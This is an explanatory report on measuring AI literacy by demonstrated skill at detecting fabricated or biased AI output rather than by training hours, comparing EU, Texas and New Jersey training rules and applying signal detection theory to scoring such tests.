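# Measuring AI Literacy by Demonstrated Competence Rather Than Hours Completed

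## Hours, knowledge and demonstrated competence

AI literacy is the knowledge and skill needed to use artificial intelligence (AI) systems and judge what they produce. Many rules now require training in it, and many of them track that training by course completion or course hours, as schools have done for a century. Time spent in instruction, usually called seat time, is an input measure. It counts the time that went into training, whether or not anyone learned anything. To measure demonstrated competence, an assessor has the trainee do the task, or a close simulation of it, and compares the result with a stated standard. Mastery learning applies that idea to teaching by keeping the standard fixed and letting the time vary.

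The competence at issue is the ability to catch bad AI output. Fabricated output, often called hallucination, presents invented facts, sources or findings as real. A typical example is a citation, with volume and page number, to a court decision that does not exist. Biased output is systematically skewed for or against a group or type of case, as when a screening tool ranks applicants from one group below equally qualified applicants from another. These faults require different checks. A lawyer can look up a citation to check whether the case exists, but a single skewed recommendation may look reasonable, and the skew may become visible only when someone compares many cases.

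Faulty AI output causes most of its harm when someone accepts it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, leads to over-reliance, which means accepting AI advice that is wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting AI advice that is right. A person who rejects everything an AI system produces will never pass on an invented source, but will also discard much correct work. A fair test therefore has to include both sound and faulty outputs.

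### Whether AI literacy includes judging output

Definitions of AI literacy differ on this point. Article 3(56) of the European Union's AI Act defines it as the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow the suppliers of AI systems, the organizations using them and the people affected by them "to make an informed deployment of AI systems" and to gain awareness of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harms. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the July 2026 amendments left this wording unchanged. The definition does not mention checking what a system produces once it is running. Fabrication is one of the risks of AI, but a person can know that AI systems invent sources and still miss an invented source on the page. The Act does deal with output in Article 14, on human oversight, which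 mentions automation bias by name, but that article applies only to high-risk systems and is not part of the definition of literacy.

*What Is AI Literacy?* (2020), by the researchers Duri Long and Brian Magerko, defines AI literacy more broadly, as a set of competencies for evaluating AI technologies critically, communicating and collaborating with AI, and using it as a tool. This definition explicitly includes evaluating the technology, but deciding whether a chatbot is suitable for legal research is a different skill from deciding whether one of its answers is true. The difference matters for anyone designing a course or a test. A general lecture on the risks of AI would easily fit the EU definition, and a lesson on choosing tools would partly satisfy Long and Magerko's. Missing a fabrication clearly counts as a failure of AI literacy only if the definition mentions output.

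### How time became the unit of education

Counting hours began as a response to a problem in college admissions. American high schools multiplied around 1900, and colleges could not judge diplomas from unfamiliar schools. The National Education Association had endorsed a standard unit of time spent on a subject in the late 1800s, but Laitinen's *Cracking the Credit Hour* (2012) recounts that the idea was not widely adopted until money was tied to it. In April 1905 the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie announced a $10 million pension fund for college teachers, a sum recorded in Columbia University Libraries' *Mounted checks issued by the Carnegie Foundation for Advancement of Teaching*. The new foundation's trustees had to decide which institutions were genuine colleges, and they decided that a college had to require fourteen units of high school work for admission. Time and Learning's *Moving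 Beyond Now* quotes their definition of a unit as "a course of five periods weekly throughout an academic year," which Education Week (2022) puts at 120 hours with a teacher.

Colleges adopted what became known as the Carnegie unit to gain free pensions. They soon converted their own courses too, because a professor had to teach twelve credit units to earn a full pension. Each unit was one hour a week with students over a fifteen-week semester, which was the origin of the credit hour. The foundation's 1906 annual report, which Laitinen quotes, made time spent the criterion, "not the results attained." If a class covered a year's work in plane geometry in two hours a week, the work was to count as two-fifths of a unit, however well the students knew geometry.

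In 1938 the same foundation published a direct test of whether time and learning were connected. Nearly 5,000 students at ten Pennsylvania colleges, from freshmen to seniors, had taken a twelve-hour examination in subjects ranging from science to fine arts. The examiners treated a score at the 80th percentile as equivalent to a bachelor's degree, and about a quarter of the students in each year reached it. A percentile is a rank, so some students must always fall below it, and Laitinen's suggestion that all graduating seniors ought to have reached the mark is too demanding. The study also compared different students at one time instead of following the same students through college. Still, the similar results across all four years are hard to reconcile with the idea that accumulated hours represent accumulated knowledge. The foundation's president concluded that units and credits were "not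 good enough for American education today."

Credit hours survived because they were useful for funding, scheduling and setting workloads. The definition of a credit hour that Laitinen (2013) reproduced in a conference presentation does refer to learning outcomes and evidence of achievement, but its only numerical minimum is one hour of class and two hours of outside work a week. In *The Carnegie Unit*, a study for the Carnegie Foundation, Silva, White and Toch (2015) found that the unit had some value as a guarantee that students get an opportunity to learn, but judged it "a crude proxy" at best as a measure of learning. The foundation has since begun an effort to replace time as the essential measure, which its president expects to take about a decade (Carnegie Foundation, *The High School Credit-Hour*).

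Medicine, by contrast, adopted hours because doctors' knowledge was going out of date. When the American Medical Association surveyed 5,000 practicing physicians in 1955, almost a third reported no formal postgraduate education for at least five years after their residency, as Berg notes in *CME achievement unlocked*. In 1968 the association created an award for doctors who kept up their studies, with a system of continuing medical education (CME) credits to determine who had earned it.

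Medical licenses still lasted for life in 1967, when a national commission proposed that doctors renew them through continuing education or by passing an examination in their specialty. New Mexico became the first state to act, in 1971. Derbyshire, who chaired the medical society committee that drafted the state's proposal, described the process in *Relicensure for Continued Practice*, a 1972 talk that the *Journal of Medical Regulation* printed in 2003. The committee considered re-examination but rejected it as "drastic and impractical." The state board instead required 120 hours of continuing education every three years, up to 40 of them from activities such as journal clubs and listening to tape recordings. Derbyshire conceded that nobody had shown that continuing education changed how doctors practice, and admitted to relying on personal observation and "tending to ignore the lack of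 scientific proof." Critics mocked the hours as "Brownie Points." Derbyshire shared some of their dissatisfaction but defended the system as the one available until somebody found a better one.

Lawyers followed within a few years. According to Harris (2006), in *MCLE*, some trace compulsory continuing legal education (CLE) to a 1973 speech in which Chief Justice Warren Burger criticized the quality of advocacy in American courts. Minnesota introduced the first requirement in 1975, when its supreme court ordered 45 hours every three years. The encyclopedia entry *Continuing Legal Education* explains that the state legislature had seemed ready to take over lawyers' education, and the court preferred to run it itself. Harris counted 43 states with compulsory CLE by 2005. Minnesota still requires 45 hours, and since 2024 lawyers there have been able to earn all of them from on-demand courses,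 according to *Legal Ethics in the Digital Age*, the course vendor NACLE's page for a course on competence and AI.

The legal profession has also considered examinations. A Maryland bar committee unanimously rejected periodic testing, citing "apparently universal opposition," and recommended course hours as an adequate basis for recertifying lawyers. Wolkin (1976), in *On Improving the Quality of Lawyering*, quotes the committee with evident impatience. In 1975, a national committee that Wolkin directed attached optional examinations to four of its voluntary courses. Of 197 lawyers on a course in agricultural tax planning, 20 handed in answers. On a course about investment companies, nobody did. These figures are awkward for Wolkin, who favored voluntary testing, and they help to explain the appeal of hours. Hours are easy to record and to compare across courses, and they spare established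 practitioners the risk of failing an examination.

### From attendance to use at work

Suppose a bar association requires two hours of AI training to keep invented citations out of court filings. A certificate of completion is evidence only that a lawyer attended. For the requirement to work, lawyers must also learn something relevant, be able to use it to tell a faulty output from a sound one, and do so in their own practice, under deadline and with nobody testing them.

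"Presence is not evidence of learning," Wolkin wrote, arguing that lawyers were unlikely to retain what they heard without preparation, participation and later application. The link between having an ability and using it may be just as weak. In a 1975 survey of Illinois lawyers that Wolkin cites, 81% gave inadequate preparation for the particular matter as a reason for substandard work. Far fewer blamed a lack of formal training in the area of law (43% of those who favored official specialization and 27% of those who opposed it). The survey collected lawyers' opinions and did not audit actual cases. If the lawyers are right, much poor work comes from people who knew what to do and did not do it, which further instruction may not fix.

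A framework from medical education helps show which measures reach which steps. In *The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance* (1990), the psychologist George Miller proposed a pyramid with four levels: "knows," "knows how," "shows how" and "does." *Revisiting Miller's pyramid in medical education* (Witheridge, Ferns and Scott-Smith, 2019) explains that Miller thought medical schools tested too much knowledge and too little conduct, and it matches each level to the usual kinds of test. The pyramid has no level for attendance. *Evaluation of a Mobile Telesimulation Unit to Train Rural and Remote Practitioners*, a trial of medical simulation training, compares Miller's levels with a standard scheme for evaluating training and finds that none corresponds to participants' reactions, such as those recorded on satisfaction forms after a course.

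| Step that an hours rule takes for granted | Miller's level | Measure that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance | None | Sign-in sheet, certificate, hours logged |
| Learning | Knows | Multiple-choice test |
| Learning, applied on paper | Knows how | Essay or written problem |
| Ability to detect | Shows how | Simulation scored against a standard |
| Use at work | Does | Observation or audit of real work |

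Suppose a lawyer asks an AI system for precedents and receives a case citation. At the "knows" level, she can state that such systems sometimes invent cases, and a multiple-choice question is enough to establish this. At the "knows how" level, she can describe a proper check: find the decision in a legal database, confirm the court and year, read the passage to see whether it supports the point, and make sure no later court has overturned it. A written problem could test this, but she could answer it perfectly without ever having caught a false citation.

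To test a lawyer at the "shows how" level, an examiner gives her an hour, a database and a draft brief with twenty citations. Three of the cited cases do not exist, and a fourth is real but does not support the point it is cited for. The examiner records how many of these four she flags (her catch rate) and how many of the sixteen sound citations she wrongly flags. This measures whether she can detect bad citations, but not whether she will check for them when a filing is due at midnight, the citations look plausible and no one has told her that some are false. That is the "does" level, and assessing it requires examining the briefs she files.

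Assessing real work may not always be the best choice. Norcini (2003), in *Work based assessment*, calls it a "sensible but still unproved assumption" that assessments of actual practice reflect routine performance much better than tests do. Real work is also hard to measure. Norcini lists problems with judging doctors by their patients' outcomes that apply to lawyers with little change. Other people contribute to the result, so a clean brief may be the work of a diligent paralegal. Some cases are harder than others, and an assessor needs a large number of them. AI output adds a further difficulty. If every citation in a brief is genuine, the lawyer may have checked them all, or the system may have made no mistakes. A simulation avoids this last problem because the examiner knows where the faults are.

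Simulations have their own weakness, because a candidate can give a correct answer without sound reasoning. Witheridge and colleagues raise this objection to the staged clinical examinations used in medical schools, citing a study of 65 fourth-year students in which examination scores did not correlate with scores for diagnostic reasoning. The study was small and came from one institution, but the objection also applies to the lawyer. She might flag an invented case because its name sounds odd, and would then miss one with a plausible name. Witheridge and colleagues suggest having candidates explain their thinking aloud. For citations, it would be simpler to check a record of her database searches to see whether she looked the case up.

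## What AI training rules require people to complete

The European Union judges compliance with its AI training rule by the measures employers take, Texas by completed courses, and New Jersey by credit hours. None of the three requires anyone to show that they can tell a faulty AI output from a sound one.

### The European Union: measures without a level

Article 4 of the AI Act applies to "providers," which develop AI systems and put them on the market or into use under their own name, and to "deployers," which use AI systems in their work. It covers their staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf, such as contractors. As enacted in 2024, it required these organizations to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy." The measures had to suit the staff's knowledge and experience, the setting in which they would use the systems, and the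 people affected.

The Act never defined "sufficient," but the word referred to what staff could do. Suppose a recruitment agency shows its staff a half-hour video on AI, and a recruiter then forwards a ranking that plainly favors one group of applicants. Under the original wording, a regulator could have argued that the recruiter's AI literacy was insufficient for the job, and the agency would have had to reply that it had done its best.

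The July 2026 amendments weakened that argument. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that organizations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" but need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual." The regulator can still ask what the agency did and whether it suited the recruiter's background and work, because that part of the article survived, but building a case on the recruiter's mistake would be much harder.

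The change is smaller than it first appears, since "to their best extent" already made this a duty of effort, but the effort now has a different aim. An employer trying to ensure a sufficient level of literacy has some reason to find out what level its staff have reached, while one supporting the development of literacy can do so without ever finding out.

The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have gone further, lifting the duty from companies altogether and leaving the Commission and the member states to encourage them to train their staff. The final text keeps a weaker duty on companies and gives public bodies a supporting role. The Commission must publish practical examples of compliance, and the Act's advisory board of member states must adopt recommendations on promoting literacy, including common objectives. These recommendations could bring a standard back as guidance.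 An objective such as "can identify an invented source" would be much easier to test than "understands the risks of AI."

Neither version of Article 4 mentions hours, courses, certificates or tests. An employer could comply with a workshop, a written guide or supervised practice, and is free to use a detection test.

Another of the amendments, the new Article 4a, lets companies process sensitive personal data, under strict safeguards, where they need it to detect and correct bias in AI systems. Its drafters evidently expected that finding bias would sometimes require data on the groups affected. Even a well-trained employee who sees one recommendation at a time doesn't have that data.

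### Texas: a certified course every year

Texas has a more definite requirement. *H.B. No. 3512*, which took effect in September 2025, requires state employees who use a computer for at least a quarter of their duties to complete a certified AI course every year. Elected and appointed officers of state agencies must do the same, as must local government employees and officials who have access to a government computer system and meet the 25% threshold. In school districts, only the cybersecurity coordinator must take the course annually, and each district sets the arrangements for other staff.

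The threshold depends on computer use, not AI use. A records clerk who types all day but never opens a chatbot must take the course, while a state inspector who spends a tenth of the week at a computer, having a chatbot draft enforcement letters, does not have to.

The Texas Department of Information Resources, the state's technology agency, must certify at least five AI training courses a year. To qualify, a course must focus on how employees might use AI in their duties and must teach "best practices on literacy in deploying and operating" the technology. Neither criterion mentions checking an AI system's output. According to the department's application form, it evaluates a course's content and materials, so certification is based on what the course teaches.

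By early May 2026 the department had received 87 applications, certified 57 courses and declined 21, according to Government Technology's *DIR Advances Statewide Artificial Intelligence Governance Work*. The department has also extended existing certifications to the end of August 2027 without changing its criteria. An employee could therefore take a course in the summer of 2027 that was written for the 2025–26 training year, even though AI systems and their typical errors change within months.

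#### How long the courses last

The law's only instruction on length is that AI courses must be "equal in length" to the state's certified cybersecurity courses. The phrase already appears in a Texas Legislature analysis of an earlier version of the bill, under which the state's cybersecurity council was to advise on the AI courses. The final law gives that role to an advisory body on AI but still ties the length of the courses to cybersecurity training.

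The cybersecurity courses vary in length, so the comparison does not establish how long an AI course should be. Texas Cyber Command's *FY 26-27 Training Program Certification Standards* lists compulsory topics but sets no minimum time. The agency's *State Certified Cybersecurity Training Programs* lists 86 approved courses for the 2027 fiscal year. Many last between half an hour and an hour, one lasts four hours and one lasts 40.

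AI courses also vary in length. Microassist's *DIR-Certified AI Awareness Training* takes about an hour. Breach Secure Now's *Texas DIR Cybersecurity and AI Courses* advertises a certified AI course of about 11 minutes, followed by a 10-question test. The company's cybersecurity course runs for about 16 minutes before its test, though the state lists it as half an hour. An employee who finishes either AI course has met the requirement for the year, and the completion figures do not distinguish between the two.

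#### Whether the courses include a test

The statute does not require a test. The cybersecurity standards "strongly recommend, but do not require" an assessment of learning outcomes. At least three of the approved cybersecurity courses have no assessment, and one of those also provides no proof of completion.

It is less clear whether the department's standards for AI courses go further. One vendor's page, The AI Ally's *Texas Public Sector AI Awareness Training*, advertises assessments that meet a state requirement for a test with an 80% pass mark. This is a sales claim, and nothing in the statute supports it. Some certified courses include a test, but its presence reveals little about what it measures. A ten-question test could ask employees which of ten AI answers were wrong, or it could ask them to recall what the video had just told them. The recall test would be easier to write, and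 both would lead to the same certificate.

TMLIRP's *Artificial Intelligence Awareness Training*, produced by an insurance pool for Texas local governments, is one example of what employees may be taught. Its slides warn that AI "may be confident but inaccurate or outdated," mention bias in a single line about data gaps, and tell employees to "verify facts independently." They contain no example of a false answer, no method for verifying one and no exercise, though a presenter could add all of these. From the slides alone, employees would learn that errors occur, which is the "knows" level of Miller's pyramid, but would not practice finding them.

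The cybersecurity standards come closer to testing competence than the AI law does. They require courses to teach staff to identify the signs of common attacks, and they recommend phishing simulations, in which an organization sends its own staff imitation scam emails and records who falls for them. The AI law suggests nothing similar. An AI equivalent would slip drafts with planted errors into ordinary work and record who caught them.

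#### What officials report and what they risk

Local governments must verify and report completion and arrange periodic audits. The state's form lets them enter the percentage of employees who finished. According to guidance in County Progress, a publication for Texas county officials, counties must file by August 31 each year and use a certified course even if they employ a dedicated AI officer. The department helped write the guidance.

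*Understanding Texas AI Training Requirements*, from the training vendor Government AI Academy, lists exemptions for people on several kinds of leave and for people who have lost access to a local government's computers because they did not take the training. There is no exemption for people who can already do what the course teaches.

The heaviest penalty falls on local governments that receive certain state grants. They must certify compliance when they apply to the criminal justice division for the grants. If the division finds that a local government did not comply, the government must pay the state the full amount of the grant and cannot receive another for two years. State agencies have the lighter obligation of certifying compliance in their strategic plans. Individual employees can lose computer access, and school boards gained the power to enforce cybersecurity training this way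 in 2021, according to *Legislative update training and staff development*, a summary from the Texas Association of School Boards.

These penalties create a perverse incentive. A county can protect its grant by having all its employees sit through the 11-minute course. It would risk the grant if it instead spent a day testing them on faulty AI output, unless it first persuaded the department to certify the exercise.

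### Credit hours in New Jersey and class hours in Beijing

New Jersey's rule sets its requirement in credit hours. Lawyers there must take 24 hours of continuing legal education every two years. Under the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Amendments to the Regulations of the Board on Continuing Legal Education* (2026), at least one of those hours must be in "technology-related subjects" from January 2027. The change first affects lawyers whose two-year cycle ends in December 2027, who will report in early 2028.

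The definition of these subjects begins with AI, including generative AI, but also covers electronic evidence, cybersecurity, responses to data breaches, electronic legal research and the oversight of outside vendors. The court revised the definition after public comments, and it closely follows New York's. A lawyer could satisfy the requirement with an hour on passwords and data breaches without hearing about invented citations. That breadth is defensible in a rule about technology generally, since a stolen client file can do as much harm as a false citation. But it also means the court could not tell how many lawyers had received any training in AI, even if every lawyer complied.

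The rule requires lawyers to "demonstrate" compliance, which they do by certifying it themselves and keeping records. The amendments require no test and specify no sanction for missing the technology credit. A course provider could still use the hour well by filling it with the exercise described earlier, in which a lawyer checks a draft brief with twenty citations. But a lawyer who missed every false citation would earn the same credit as one who caught them all.

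The same 24 hours must include two on diversity, inclusion and the elimination of bias. The rule does not connect this requirement to AI, though a provider could by having lawyers examine recommendations from a biased screening tool.

Requirements for schools also use hours. The Beijing municipal education commission's plan for 2025 to 2027 requires primary and secondary schools to provide at least eight class hours of AI education a year, either as a separate course or within other subjects. This gives schools a practical instruction about how much to timetable, much as the Carnegie unit did.

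### The rules compared

| Rule | Who is covered | What counts as compliance | Required test | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 4, original text | Staff of AI providers and deployers, and others operating AI for them | Best efforts to ensure a "sufficient level" of literacy | None | No penalty stated in the article |
| EU Article 4, since July 2026 | The same people | Measures to support the development of literacy | None | No penalty stated in the article |
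| Texas H.B. 3512 | State and local employees who use a computer for at least 25% of their duties, and many officials | One certified course a year | None in the statute; some courses include one | Local governments can have to repay grants and lose eligibility for two years; individuals can lose computer access |
| New Jersey technology credit | Lawyers licensed in the state | One credit hour in 24 every two years, certified by the lawyer | None | No sanction stated in the amendments |

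The Texas rule is the strictest in the table, and its strictness is about completing training. The original Article 4 was the only rule that referred to a level of literacy, but it provided no way to measure that level.

### The administrative case for hours

Administrators have good reasons to count courses and hours. An auditor can check a certificate in seconds, years after the course, without knowing anything about AI. Testing people's judgment is much more work. Someone has to write faulty AI outputs for the test, confirm that they contain the intended errors, keep them secret, replace them as AI systems change, and set a pass mark. The employer also needs a policy for people who fail. It may have to retrain them, restrict their work or let them try again, and each choice can lead to a grievance. A completion rule avoids most of this because almost anyone who attends can comply.

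Severe penalties strengthen the case for measuring completion. Texas can demand repayment of an entire grant. If repayment depended on test scores, a county would have good reason to challenge the questions, the scoring and the pass mark, and its complaint would be fair if its staff had faced harder questions than a neighboring county's. A record that 940 of 1,000 employees finished a certified course is much harder to dispute. Requiring hours also sets a minimum exposure to the subject, a benefit that Silva and colleagues found in the Carnegie unit.

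In practice, though, the rules deliver less than their defenders might hope. Texas counts 11 minutes of training the same as an hour, and New Jersey gives the same credit for a class on AI as for one on data breaches, so uniform records can cover very different training. An audit of completion can show only that the records are accurate. Completion figures are hard to dispute largely because they don't measure whether the training worked, which is what people would dispute.

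Requiring a set number of hours also saves effort mainly for the people who check compliance. If 2,000 county employees take a one-hour course, the county pays for 2,000 hours of working time. The 11-minute course would take about 370 hours, plus the time for its test. If the longer course teaches nothing extra, the county has wasted the difference, up to about 1,600 hours, and couldn't tell from its completion figures. Testing employees first and exempting those who passed could recover some of that time. Whether this saved money overall would depend on how many passed and what the test cost to build and maintain.

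Testing a random sample of people would avoid some of the difficulty of testing everyone. Suppose an agency with 10,000 covered employees kept its annual course but also gave 200 of them, chosen at random, a short task with planted errors and no penalty for a poor score. If half of the sample reached the standard, the agency could estimate the share among all 10,000 to within about seven percentage points, with 95% confidence. It could report this figure beside its completion rate. Nobody would lose a job or a grant over a badly written question, so people would have much less reason to dispute the results. However, a sample cannot certify any particular person, so this approach suits a large government workforce better than lawyers who each sign their own court filings.

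## How to score the detection of bad AI output

When an agency plants errors in some AI answers and asks staff to flag the faulty ones, some flags will be right and others wrong. The catch rate alone is easy to game, because anyone who flags every answer catches every fault. Signal detection theory deals with this by measuring how well a person distinguishes faulty answers from sound ones separately from how readily they flag answers in general.

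### Hits, misses and false alarms

Flagging a faulty answer is a hit, and accepting it is a miss. Flagging a sound answer is a false alarm, and accepting it is a correct acceptance. Here are the results for two imaginary employees, Ana and Ben, who each judged the same 20 answers, 10 of them faulty.

| Result | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers flagged (hits) | 9 | 7 |
| Faulty answers accepted (misses) | 1 | 3 |
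| Sound answers flagged (false alarms) | 8 | 1 |
| Sound answers accepted (correct acceptances) | 2 | 9 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 70% |
| False alarm rate | 80% | 10% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.44 | 1.81 |

Ana has the higher catch rate, but she flagged sound answers almost as often as faulty ones. Ben missed two more faults than she did and raised only one false alarm. The sensitivity score, written d′ and pronounced "d prime," combines the two rates:

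d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. Ana's d′ is 1.282 − 0.842, or 0.44. Ben's is 0.524 − (−1.282), or 1.81. Someone who flags faulty and sound answers at the same rate has a d′ of 0.

The formula assumes that each answer seems more or less suspicious to the reader. Faulty answers seem more suspicious on average, but the two kinds overlap, and d′ is the distance between their averages. The reader flags any answer whose suspiciousness passes a personal threshold, called the criterion. Lowering the criterion raises both the catch rate and the false alarm rate but doesn't change d′. If Ben lowered his until he caught 90% of faults, as Ana does, the theory predicts that he would wrongly flag about 30% of sound answers, compared with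 her 80%. (This assumes two bell curves of equal width, which 20 answers are too few to check.) A law firm worried about invented citations may reasonably want a low criterion and can tell Ben to flag more, but an instruction won't make Ana better at telling faulty answers from sound ones.

The percentage of correct judgments, 55% for Ana and 80% for Ben, would have ranked them the same way. This measure works here because half the answers were faulty. *Deceptively simple*, an article on lie detection, explains how it misleads when true and false items are unequal in number. If 19 of 20 answers are sound, a person who accepts everything without reading it is right 95% of the time.

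Published hit rates need careful reading because researchers define a hit differently. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* defines it as recognizing true information, while *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) defines it as following correct AI advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues analyzed more than 41,000 judgments from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When people disagreed with an AI system, they adopted its advice 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.43, almost exactly the same as Ana's, and like Ana, these people rejected most of the sound output they saw.

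### What happens when faults are rare

Half the answers in Ana and Ben's test were faulty. At work the share may be closer to 5%, or 50 in every 1,000 answers. At her test rates, Ana would flag 45 of those 50 and 760 sound answers, so about 6% of her flags would be right, compared with 53% in the test. Ben would flag 35 faulty answers and 95 sound ones, so about 27% of his flags would be right, compared with 88% in the test. Ana would catch ten more faulty answers than Ben but raise 665 more false alarms, which would take about 55 hours to check at five minutes each.

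The calculation assumes that both of them would flag as readily at work as in the test, but they probably wouldn't. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, the kind of task that baggage screeners and radiologists do. Each compared a condition in which about half the trials contained a target with one in which targets were rarer, usually 2–5% of trials. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one (a very large standardized difference of 1.80), while their sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

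A shift like this could make Ben much less useful, even though he could still tell sound answers from bad ones equally well. If he kept his d′ of 1.81 but became cautious enough to flag only 1% of sound answers, his catch rate would fall from 70% to about 30%.

People still miss many rare targets when told how rare they are. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. Students who knew that 10% of the images showed cancerous cells still missed 51% of them. Taking a majority vote among seven students raised the miss rate slightly, because a majority vote is wrong whenever most of the voters are.

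Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies that gave people feedback after every trial, presumably because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. In a field experiment on a medical labeling platform, Epping and colleagues kept cancerous cells at 20% of the unlabeled images but varied their share of the practice images, which came with feedback. Raising that share from 20% to 50% reduced misses. An employer could similarly mix practice sets containing many faults into a job where faults in AI output are uncommon.

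These studies used images, and checking a citation is slower and more deliberate than scanning an X-ray, so the size of the effect may differ. But test designers face the same problem. If 5% of the answers are faulty, a 20-answer test contains only one fault, and the catch rate can only be 0% or 100%. Making half the answers faulty gives a far better estimate of d′, but the resulting catch rate will probably overstate the share of faults people would catch at work.

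### How much twenty answers can show

Ben caught 7 of 10 faults. The 95% interval for his catch rate is about 40% to 89%, using the Wilson method, a standard way to calculate margins of error for percentages. In the long run, he might miss most faults or only about one in ten. His lead over Ana is also unproven, because the usual approximation gives a d′ between 0.5 and 3.1 for him and between −0.9 and 1.8 for her, and those ranges overlap a good deal. If Ben had caught 70 of 100 faults, the interval for his catch rate would be narrower, at 60–78%.

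This is a serious problem for certifying individuals. If a bar association required lawyers to catch 8 of 10 planted faults, a lawyer whose true catch rate was 70% would pass 38% of the time, or 62% if allowed one retake with new answers. A lawyer whose true rate was 90% would fail 7% of the time. Requiring 80 of 100 would cut the weaker lawyer's chance of passing to less than 2%, but a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound answers, at five minutes each, would take nearly 17 hours.

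Perfect scores are also a problem on short tests, because z(100%) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people could recognize AI teammates, used a common correction that adds half a hit to the number of hits and one to the number of items. With that correction, the d′ for a perfect score depends on the length of the test. It is about 3.4 for ten faulty and ten sound answers, and about 5.2 for a test ten times as long.

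Comparing groups is much easier because individual luck averages out. If 200 employees each judged ten faulty answers, their average catch rate would be accurate to within about three percentage points, assuming their true rates had a standard deviation of about 15 points. The employees should see different faults, though. If all 200 judged the same ten, the average would precisely measure how well people spot those ten faults but might not apply to others.

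The pass rate on a short test can be misleading even when it is calculated across many employees. If every employee in an agency had a true catch rate of 70%, 38% would pass a test that required 8 of 10, and the agency might conclude that it had a competent minority and a majority in need of help. With a short test, the agency would do better to report average catch and false alarm rates than the share of staff who passed.

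### Why bias needs more than one output

Each answer so far could be judged faulty or sound by itself, but biased output often can't be. A reference letter that praises a woman for her warmth may be accurate and kind, so a reader may have to compare it with letters for men to detect bias. *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (2023) measured gender bias in AI-written reference letters this way, comparing letters for men and women on qualities such as formality and positivity.

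A test can supply the comparison by using pairs. The designer gives a screening tool the same job application twice, changing only the details that indicate the applicant's group, and shows the reader both recommendations. AI output varies between runs, so the designer should first run each version several times to check that the difference comes from those details and not from chance. The weakness of pairs is that the designer has already set up the comparison for the reader. A recruiter never sees the same applicant twice with a different name, so someone who spots the skew in a side-by-side test may never think to look for it at work.

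The alternative is to have people judge a whole batch of recommendations, but the batches have to be large. Suppose a tool recommends 60% of the applicants from one group and 40% of equally qualified applicants from another. In a batch with 20 applicants from each group, it would typically recommend 12 from the first and 8 from the second. A fair tool that recommended half of each group would produce a gap at least that wide about a quarter of the time, so even a statistician could not confidently call the batch biased. With 100 applicants from each group, a fair tool would produce a gap of 60 to 40 or wider in fewer than 1 in 100 batches. A test with ten biased and ten fair batches of that size would contain 4,000 recommendations.

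No one can usefully read 4,000 recommendations, so a better test is whether a recruiter asks for the recommendation rates by group, compares applicants with similar qualifications, and interprets the result correctly.

One overall score can hide a reader's own biases. *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence* describes a test that measures how well people tell true claims from false ones (d′), with separate scores for claims that suit their politics and claims that don't. A test for recruiters could likewise score the detection of unfair recommendations against women and against men separately, because a recruiter who caught only one kind would get a middling overall score.

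### What searching adds

Letting people look things up changes what a test measures. *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) showed 560 American adults nine questions with AI answers, of which three were correct, three slightly wrong and three badly wrong. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw the top three Google results for each question. The last group had to search for each question themselves and upload a screenshot of the results. Everyone rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

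| Average accuracy rating | Correct answers | Slightly wrong | Badly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Three fixed results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Without search results, people rated slightly wrong answers only 0.32 points below correct ones. The gap grew to 0.62 points when they saw fixed search results and 0.74 when they ran their own searches. Running their own searches also made people more confident in their ratings and, unlike fixed results, raised their opinion of correct answers. But even after searching, they rated slightly wrong answers above the middle of the scale on average.

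The conditions were favorable. About 91% of the searches turned up at least one correct answer, but a search on an obscure point of law might not. People in the last group also had to search, so the experiment shows what searching can do for people who do it but doesn't show how many would choose to search.

Average ratings are also a weaker measure than d′. The psychologist Higham has shown that the gap between ratings of true and false items can change because people use the scale differently, even if they are no better or worse at telling the items apart. He recommends measures such as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen sound item above a randomly chosen faulty one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The search experiment did not report this measure, but its results are reassuring because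 ratings of correct answers held steady or rose, whereas general suspicion would have lowered them along with the rest. With only nine answers per person, the design is suitable for comparing groups but not for grading individuals.

Research on misinformation shows that the scoring method can change the conclusion. In Bad News, an online game meant to teach people to recognize manipulation, players pose as spreaders of fake news. Early evaluations counted the game as a success when players trusted false headlines less afterward. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, object that players who had come to distrust all headlines would produce the same result. They also followed up an Indian study that had found a clear improvement using different headlines before and after the game. When they swapped the two sets for half of their 150 participants,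 the improvement disappeared, which suggests that the second set may have been easier. The dispute continues, since Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, re-analyzed 33 experiments and found that such games and videos do help people tell reliable news from unreliable news. Anyone testing staff before and after an AI course should include sound answers as well as flawed ones, and swap the two test sets for half of the staff.

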